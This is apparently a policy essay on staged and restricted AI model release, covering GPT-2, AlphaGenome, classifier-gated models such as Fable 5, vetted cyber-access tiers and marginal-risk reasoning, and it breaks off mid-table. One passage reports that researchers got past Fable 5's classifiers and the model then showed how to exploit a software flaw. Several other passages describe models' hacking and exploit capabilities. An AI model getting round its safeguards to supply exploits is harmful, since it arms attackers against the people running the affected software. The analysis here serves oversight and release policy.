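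OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so the delay led the students to assemble a public substitute called OpenWebText. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the full GPT-2 model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. The claim about replication held up well, but the one about countermeasures is less certain, since OpenAI's four partner institutions could study the full model from August and everyone else had the smaller versions. Still, researchers outside those institutions, which OpenAI had chosen itself, had to wait for the full model.

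### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Most of OpenAI's best evidence came from partners with private access to the full model, so it could have learned much the same without publishing the smaller versions. The public releases let OpenAI see uses that nobody had planned. One developer built a website where anyone could try the model, and another built a tool that completed programmers' code. OpenAI learned something useful from these projects, but little about danger.

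The early caution still seems reasonable. In February 2019 OpenAI did not know how convincing readers would find the text or how quickly others would copy the model, and people could use a smaller version in the meantime. The last three months are much harder to defend as a safety measure. Once a model of the same size was public, q was close to 1, so withholding OpenAI's own version could prevent very little. The delay probably also did little harm, because most people could make do with the 774-million-parameter model or the students' copy.

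Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI gave a different reason for finishing the plan, saying it wanted to provide a "test case" of a complete staged release. The inequality leaves out the value of setting an example. The GPT-2 release showed later developers how to share a model with outside researchers before publishing it. It was a less useful example of how to decide whether to proceed, because OpenAI never said in advance what would make it stop.

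### AlphaGenome, from a tool to a download

DeepMind opened AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025, at first only through an API and only for non-commercial research. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) called this a preview in *AlphaGenome* and said DeepMind planned to release the model later, without giving a date. They expected scientists to then fine-tune it on their own data. They also invited researchers to suggest uses and send feedback through a public forum.

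DeepMind published AlphaGenome's code and weights on 28 January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reported. "Open-sources" is accurate for the code, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but not for the weights, which have a separate licence that excludes companies.

Anyone who wants the weights fills in a form on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and accepts the terms. The site processes requests immediately, whereas DeepMind reviews each application for AlphaFold 3's weights. An instant form may discourage people who read the terms, but it doesn't check whether applicants are telling the truth.

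Under Google DeepMind's terms, only individuals and non-commercial organisations may use the weights, and they may not do research on behalf of a company. Journalism is the only exception. Fine-tuned versions must also stay non-commercial. Users may share copies, even publicly, if they attach the terms.

The terms also let Google end anyone's right to use the model at any time, after which that person must delete every copy. Google can change the terms too, usually with 14 days' notice, and users who disagree must stop using the model. AlphaFold 2's Creative Commons licence gives DeepMind no such power. In practice, the difference matters mostly to organisations that obey contracts. Because users may pass copies on, Google may not know who has one, so it cannot actually undo the release, despite these terms.

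DeepMind published the model's training, validation and test data along with the weights, except for one collection of tissue data that it had no licence to share. It had not done this for AlphaFold 2. Training also took surprisingly little compute. DeepMind trained a single AlphaGenome model in four hours on 256 of Google's own AI chips, or about 1,000 chip-hours. OpenFold's retraining of AlphaFold 2 took about 50,000 chip-hours, though on different chips.

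That figure leaves out the design work and AlphaGenome's distillation, in which a final model learned from the first ones. Even so, a company barred from using the weights could probably afford to train something similar from the code and public data, if the data licences allowed it. The ban on commercial use protects DeepMind's finished model better than it protects the underlying method.

### What the API stage added

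DeepMind offered AlphaGenome through an API before releasing the weights, so the step it could reverse came first. If early users had found something alarming, DeepMind could have closed the API and withheld the weights. It had said it planned to release them but had given no date, so the plan would have been easier to abandon than the six-month promise it made under pressure over AlphaFold 3.

It is less clear that DeepMind learned much from the stage. In June 2025, Avsec and Latysheva listed the model's main weaknesses: it struggled with the influence of DNA more than 100,000 letters away, it needed to get better at telling cells and tissues apart, and nobody had validated it for predictions about an individual's genome. After seven months of use by outside scientists, the Hugging Face page listed the same limitations almost word for word and no new ones. DeepMind may have fixed smaller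 faults in the meantime, or learned how to run the service reliably, but neither is a reason to withhold weights.

Avsec and Latysheva did not mention misuse as a reason for starting with an API, so it would be wrong to count AlphaGenome's release as a safety success. Releasing the API first would have suited a risky model well, but DeepMind evidently didn't see AlphaGenome as one.

The Atlas followed in September 2026, but the earlier decision to release the weights was more consequential. Academics had been able to run the model themselves since January, so the Atlas mainly saved them time and computing.

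DeepMind then returned to hosting with AlphaGenome 2, which it launched on 11 November 2026 with API access for non-commercial research. *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that access for commercial research was in a small preview. Toolome, the directory of biology tools, checked the licence the day after the launch and lists the model as API-only, with its weights unreleased. The software that sends requests to AlphaGenome 2 is open under Apache 2.0. Someone who sees only that licence could be misled into thinking the model is open too, but nobody can run the model with this software alone.

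### Four DeepMind releases compared

| | First public access | Later steps | Wait for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Code and weights, July 2021 | Database and notebook, within about a week | None |
| AlphaFold 3 | Hosted server, May 2024 | Code, and weights on request, November 2024 | Six months |
| AlphaGenome | API, June 2025 | Code and weights, January 2026; Atlas, September 2026 | Seven months |
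| AlphaGenome 2 | API, November 2026 | None so far | Still unreleased |

Since 2024, DeepMind has released each of these models first as a hosted tool, a change from AlphaFold 2, but the reason isn't clear from the dates alone. DeepMind said it released AlphaFold 2 in several forms to meet several needs. For AlphaFold 3, Kohli gave a commercial reason, to protect Isomorphic Labs' work on new drugs. For AlphaGenome, Avsec and Latysheva said the API would advance research, but they didn't explain why the weights would come later.

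An anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News blamed corporate pressure. The commenter also pointed out that the model could run on a single A100 chip and was unlikely to earn Google's cloud business much money, which somewhat weakens the accusation. The comment is one annoyed reader's view of the release and is not evidence of what DeepMind intended.

The licence is better evidence of a commercial motive. DeepMind excluded companies at every step and later directed them to Google Cloud. A developer worried mainly about misuse would have little reason to admit universities but not drug companies, since a dangerous user could work at either. Commercial interests therefore probably explain who may use AlphaGenome, but they explain much less well why academics had to wait seven months for a free model.

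Peer review may explain that wait. DeepMind published AlphaGenome's weights the same month *Nature* published the paper, so readers of the final paper could run the model it described. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid protests like those over the AlphaFold 3 paper, though it hasn't said so.

Academics are in a better position with AlphaGenome 2 than they were in June 2025. They can download the first model and query the second, much as people in 2019 could download a smaller GPT-2 while OpenAI held back the largest. They also have less need to fine-tune, because the new model can use data from their own cells. In tests by Gayoso and colleagues, it beat even a fine-tuned version of the first model. Scientists can now use hosted access for some of the work that Avsec and Latysheva had said would require the full release.

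That reduces the drawbacks of waiting for the weights but doesn't remove them. Academics still cannot inspect AlphaGenome 2, modify it or keep a fixed copy, and most companies have no access to it. If DeepMind follows the first model's schedule, it will publish the weights around June 2027. If a journal publishes the paper and the weights stay private, peer review will no longer explain the delay well, and a commercial reason will look much more likely.

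## Restricted access to general-purpose models

AlphaGenome 2 does one kind of job, so DeepMind can weigh the risks of that job and decide how to release the whole model. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, use the same weights to write software, summarise contracts and plan laboratory work. In 2026 their developers worried most about hacking, which nobody can cleanly separate from programming because a model must be good at finding flaws in software to repair it well.

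Open weights give everyone all of a general-purpose model's skills at once. Nobody can build a full prediction database for such a model, although a developer can still publish individual results. A host can offer some skills and block others, but the text of a request often doesn't show what it is for. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may send the same request x. The rule r(u, x) therefore has to depend much more on u, the person asking, than it did for AlphaFold.

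### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also gave them up to $100 million of free use. In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

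Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so the aim of Project Glasswing was to give defenders a head start. The company also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. OpenAI had set no such condition for GPT-2, though Anthropic would itself judge when it had met its condition.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for anyone to use, and Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the earlier notation, the user gets f(x) if r(u, x) = 1 and g(x), the weaker model's answer,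 if r(u, x) = 0. An honest user whose request is flagged therefore loses only the difference between f(x) and g(x), rather than the whole answer, as would happen with a refusal.

On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, and most customers barely noticed. But Anthropic at first sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose the better model for much of a working day. The company had some reason for caution, because in one test its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need that skill, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later adjusted the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

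Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could check. The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

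Anthropic complied the same day, which shows how quickly a host can withdraw a model. But a business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks, over what may have been a minor fault. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

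Anthropic has kept the pairing since, upgrading both models in September and again on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By default, Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

The November scores suggest that the safeguards now matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the 61.7% scored by September's restricted model, Mythos 5.1. If the classifiers failed, many more people than Anthropic has vetted would have access to serious hacking skills.

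### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, because a developer gains when people believe its models are powerful. In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

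Epoch gave two reasons why some people had concluded that the two models were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a clear improvement, with large gains on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

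Most of the tests in Epoch's index measure exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Either a better model or $100 million of free use could explain the increase. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

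Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably stood out by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This makes the April restriction easier to justify. Anthropic mostly limited access to exploitation skill, which attackers need most, while defenders outside Glasswing could still search their code with models already on sale. Those defenders did lose some ability to confirm suspected flaws, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real.

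### Who qualifies for fewer safeguards

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identity. In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On 6 October, Anthropic moved towards the same system by replacing its list of chosen partners with three tiers that people apply for. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

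| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Proof of identity or business registration; target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Evidence of past security work, background checks; target of two weeks |
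| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Tests on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government; no target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, checking patches | Identity checks, legal declarations, monitoring |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, checking exploits | The same kinds of checks |

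The companies differ most over people who work alone. An independent researcher can apply for OpenAI's higher tier but only for Anthropic's lowest. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These checks are much stronger than AlphaFold Server's request for a Google account, but they favour established firms over talented newcomers.

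Approved users can get very different capabilities. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced hacking requests, such as gaining extra privileges on a system. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. OpenAI removes the filters around the model for Daybreak Blue users, but this raised completion only to 2% because the model had also learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for Daybreak Red, completed 95%. To achieve this, OpenAI had to change the weights, θ, as well as the rule r. The test covers only the riskiest requests, so it gives little evidence about the routine work for which most defenders would use Blue.

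OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had delayed the model for more safety tests. It released Astra to Daybreak organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its strongest hacking features. A head start of days is too short for most defenders to fix much, so almost all of the public's protection has to come from the safeguards.

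Vetting also gives developers power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms, and AI companies help decide who gets it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that an independent body certify which models need restricted access and set the conditions. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. So far the only outside check in the table is the US government's part in Specialized Access, and a hospital in Brazil or a bank in India might reasonably doubt that this check is independent.

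Google DeepMind's safety framework treats access for trusted researchers and governments as a "low-risk" restricted release, separate from public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. This is reasonable if users are vetted well, but if the vetting is weak, a release that deserves closer scrutiny could be labeled low-risk.

A host can also give people a model's results without letting them prompt it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code since August. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Restricting both input and output in this way suits users who only want to fix their code. The list is still dangerous if a customer plans to attack others who run the same code. Anthropic says the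 tool is for code that the customer owns.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its twelve days

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. In the twelve days between, outsiders could use the model only through a host.

Moonshot had also tried data exclusion, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the exclusion removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase. The result looks slightly better when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

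Data exclusion seems to have worked much better for Evo 2. A model whose training data excludes a family of viruses has few other ways to learn about them. But a general-purpose model learns how software works from ordinary code, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Developers could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still get a model that is good at hacking. Removing much more of that skill would probably make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers pay for.

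Twelve days is enough time for outsiders to run standard tests and for a host to notice crude misuse, but not for much else. Anthropic's new classifier for one narrow technique arrived 18 days after the government's order, and Anthropic planned to report on Glasswing's results within 90 days. A classifier also wouldn't have protected downloaded weights, so Moonshot would have had to retrain the model or cancel the release.

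A short stage can still prevent harm if the developer is willing to cancel the release that follows. Moonshot seems to have committed in advance to releasing the weights of its previous-generation model, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, noted that they came out "as promised". By the earlier test, a delay before a promised release does little for safety. It may be useful commercially, though, because customers can try the model while other companies prepare to host it.

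### How long a skill stays scarce

Restricting access to a model limits who can use its capabilities only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Researchers usually express the lag between closed and open-weight models in months. They take the best open-weight model's score and calculate how long ago a closed model first reached it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December, he estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January.

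Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag at six to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so that figure may already be too high. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported an earlier AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

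These figures depend on which models the researcher compares. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, a reader worked out that one open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind one group of closed models and eight or nine months behind others that had passed the same thresholds. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves or share only with vetted users, and open-weight models are further behind those.

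If open models lag by six to seven months, open weights with hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's would appear between early October and early November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open models would need 13 or 14 months to match it if they kept following the trend at the same distance. The jump from 33% to 81% between two Kimi models makes the earlier dates look more plausible, although nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

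Restricting access for even half a year can be valuable, because flaws fixed in that time stay fixed for people who install the update. It helps much less with software that nobody checked and old machines that nobody updates.

In tests by the American and British governments, Kimi K3, a model attackers can now download, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers gave the model its initial access. Still, someone with the weights can keep trying without a host watching. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, though a real target might notice the attacks long before then.

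Hosted access may itself shorten the lag. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable. If he is right, Fable's classifiers might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but trailed badly at hacking, since it would have had few of Fable's answers about hacking to learn from. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* dates the announcement of Kimi K3 to mid-July. Fable 5 had then been available for less than three weeks in total, which leaves some room for doubt about the accusation.

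### Publishing results without the model

In October 2026 Anthropic published a result from a Claude model that nobody outside the company could use. The result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements holds". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Most researchers had believed that the exponent must grow in proportion to n whatever the method, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The model found the core of the method on 16 October without human help.

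This resembles a prediction database in some ways. Anthropic kept the model private and published its output for an input the company had chosen. Anyone can use that output, and Anthropic cannot take it back.

DeepMind chose which predictions to publish before it knew what they would be, and it included the low-confidence ones. An AI company usually chooses what to publish after seeing its model's answers. If it reports only the successes, readers cannot tell whether the model solves one such problem in two or one in a thousand.

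A predicted structure describes one protein, whereas an algorithm for 3-SAT works on every 3-SAT problem, so publishing a single output can release a general capability. People can also build on that output without access to the model. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement. Readers can also take less on trust than with a predicted protein structure, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and a computer had checked OpenAI's proof.

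A method for breaking codes would spread just as easily. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses that their models had found. They said they had told the US government about the weaknesses and saw no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These safeguards are necessary because customers might otherwise get the restricted findings by asking the models the same questions.

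DeepMind could leave viruses out of the AlphaFold database before running the model because it knew which proteins came from viruses. A developer can't screen mathematical questions that way, since the answer to a harmless-looking one may show how to break a widely used encryption method. The developer has to review each answer before deciding whether to release it, and by then any dangerous information already exists on its computers.

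Developers can publish part of a finding. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of the software flaws it had found still had no fix, so it published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short code calculated from a document that doesn't reveal the contents. Anthropic can use it to prove later that it had the document when it announced the model. Once software makers fix a flaw, Anthropic can publish the details.

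This works for a single program, but the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A weakness in a widely used code would be harder still to handle, because thousands of organisations would have to replace the code and would need to know why.

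Keeping a finding secret also helps only while nobody else can find it. Two companies refuted the same hypothesis in the same month, so another developer may well find the same weaknesses in cryptography. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She favoured careful disclosure and opposed slowing the research. Her argument supports keeping findings secret briefly, while the people who maintain the affected systems learn enough to start replacing them, but gives little support to indefinite secrecy.

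## How much misuse risk each form adds

Researchers try to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If R(A) is the harm we can expect from misuse when the public has a set of tools A, then the marginal risk of releasing a model m is

M = R(A + m) − R(A)

The added misuse risk, M, can be negative because some models help defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a broad consensus by January 2025 that open models should be judged by the risk they add.

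Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of models with public weights:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk which those defences do not handle.
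5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the dangers, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased them. People had also failed to address each other's arguments, because different studies covered different steps.

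Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had such tools. The second judgment was reasonable in February 2024, but it would have to be reassessed for the open-weight models of 2026, which can complete simulated network attacks. Published weights stay public even after the assessment that justified their release is out of date.

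The added risk also depends on the baseline. Open weights add only the misuse that a host of the same model would have stopped, which may be little if the host's safeguards are easy to get around. A database adds almost nothing except convenience if the model's weights are already public.

The framework covers only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, consider the downsides of withholding a model, or address dangers nobody has thought of.

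### DeepMind's case for releasing AlphaFold

DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts about AlphaFold 2, in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. For AlphaFold 3, it reported consulting more than 50, with expertise ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That figure covers the whole AlphaFold project, so it probably includes the original 30. In 2024 a DeepMind team also worked with outside experts on an ethics and safety assessment, which estimated how likely and how large various harms and benefits were. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the assessment.

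Griffin and colleagues judged how much risk AlphaFold 3 would add by comparing it with other available AI biology tools and with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment, including some from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 brought no "material uplift" in risk over other readily available structure predictors. They published no test results and did not define "material", so outsiders can follow their reasoning but cannot check the comparison.

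Across the two releases, DeepMind's argument runs roughly as follows:

- AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and does not design new ones.
- The hard parts of causing harm with biology lie elsewhere.
- Comparable tools and data are already public.
- Releasing AlphaFold therefore adds no material risk.

### Predicting and designing

AlphaFold does not design molecules, and at least one outside framework rates such models as lower risk for that reason. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sorts biological models into four levels of risk. Its example of a "very low" risk is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules, which is close to a description of AlphaFold 3.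 The framework would let developers release such a model to everyone, weights included. DeepMind's own terms for AlphaFold 3 are stricter.

But prediction also helps with design. Protein designers can use a structure predictor to check which of their designs are likely to fold as intended, so a good predictor makes a design tool more useful. Griffin and colleagues accept that AlphaFold's success helped protein design advance.

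People can also adapt a predictor's weights for other jobs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts seven models released since September 2024 that researchers made by fine-tuning AlphaFold 2. DeepMind adapted AlphaFold into AlphaMissense and withheld the new model's weights for safety. The premise therefore supports releasing a database, or a hosted tool that only predicts, more than it supports releasing the weights.

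### The other barriers

The experts consulted about AlphaFold 2 thought it would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained. Griffin and colleagues add that using specialised biology models takes scientific training, and that some practitioners think an attacker would find methods without AI much more practical. Two years later, Steph Guerra, lead author of a report from the policy institute RAND, still thought that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

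The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, says that physical obstacles such as laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment still matter but are weakening. AI agents, models that can use other software by themselves, may also reduce the need for training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes agents that can help a user choose a biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. It argues that evaluators who test a tool or an agent alone can miss what the two can do together.

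The marginal risk from releasing a tool can depend on which other tools are already available. Suppose a hypothetical harmful project has two hard steps, and an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through each, so the chance of completing both is 1 in 10,000. Tool A raises the chance for one step to 10%, and tool B does the same for the other. Whichever tool is released first raises the overall chance to 1 in 1,000, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. The second then raises it to 1 in 100, an increase of 0.9 points. The same tool can therefore add ten times as much risk if it is released second.

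A developer's correct assessment of a model can therefore become wrong within a few years because someone else has removed a different barrier. The host of a tool can then tighten its rules, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind considered how AlphaFold might interact with future technology, and its advisers said that future advances would need careful evaluation. That puts most of the responsibility on whoever releases the next tool. This seems fair, provided that AlphaFold would add little even for someone who had already overcome the other barriers.

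The risk also depends on whom the barriers stop. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the research centre GovAI, points out that some biological tools might make worse attacks possible rather than make attacks easier for beginners. A skilled and well-equipped group has already overcome many of the practical difficulties, so they limit less what it could do with a better model. But such a group may be able to train its own model, which lowers the marginal risk of giving it one.

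### When the last release becomes the baseline

When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, comparable public tools clearly existed for ordinary proteins, since anyone could run AlphaFold 2. The case that they existed for AlphaFold 3's new abilities was weaker. Griffin and colleagues called AlphaFold 3 "revolutionary" in the same document in which they found no material increase in risk over existing tools. These claims can both be true if the extra accuracy helps people develop drugs but does little for anyone who wants to cause harm. But then the argument that the risk is low depends on other barriers to misuse, because public tools could not yet do everything that AlphaFold 3 could. The case that comparable public tools existed was much stronger by November, when DeepMind released the weights, because Chai-1 was already available.

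DeepMind had also created much of its own baseline by publishing AlphaFold 2. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, no single release looks important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. If each new model raised the existing risk by 5%, the total would more than double after 15 releases, though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

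A developer is responsible only for the misuse risk its release adds, since withholding a model does not remove the earlier ones. This argument does not excuse the risk added by a model that is slightly better than all earlier ones.

Another reply is that the risks from similar tools do not add up in this way. A fifth structure predictor like AlphaFold 3 gives a misuser almost nothing that the other four did not. This is probably true of most models that outsiders built to match AlphaFold 3, so the worry about accumulation applies mainly to releases that add a new ability or a real gain in accuracy.

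Developers could compare the misuse risk of a new release with that of the tools available today and with that of the tools available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2020. The fixed baseline would show a slow build-up of risk that the moving one misses. A single company could do little about the total, because it includes everyone else's releases. A government or a shared standards body would have to maintain the baseline and decide how much total risk is too much.

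### Why silence is weak evidence

In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any misuse or harm" related to AlphaFold. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had used, or tried to use, an AI model to design a pathogen or toxin. These statements are reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed such misuse.

Let p be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that misuse has happened, and d the chance that it would have come to light by now. If there are no reports, and no false ones would have appeared either, the probability falls to

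p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the prior probability p that misuse has occurred is 10%. Seeing no reports of misuse lowers that probability to about 1% if misuse would come to light nine times out of ten, but only to about 9.5% if it would come to light one time in twenty.

With open weights, or a database that people can copy whole, misuse that stops short of an attack is unlikely to be detected. A host can make detection more likely, but only if it examines its records.

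A large attack would be hard to miss whichever tools the attacker used, so the absence of reports is good evidence that AlphaFold has not helped to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about failed attempts and preparations, and weaker still about the future. Griffin and colleagues note that the deliberate use of biological weapons has been extremely rare since an international ban took effect in 1975. If a tool caused one extra attack every 50 years on average, five years without one would still be about 90% likely. There is also no evidence that AlphaFold has increased the danger, so its critics cannot confidently estimate the risk either.

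### What each form offers a misuser

Someone who wanted to misuse a model might need to give it new inputs, run it many times, modify it, or do these things in secret. Open code, hosted tools and public databases differ greatly in how much of this they allow.

| What a misuser might need | Open weights | Hosted tool | Prediction database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New inputs | Any | Those the host allows | None |
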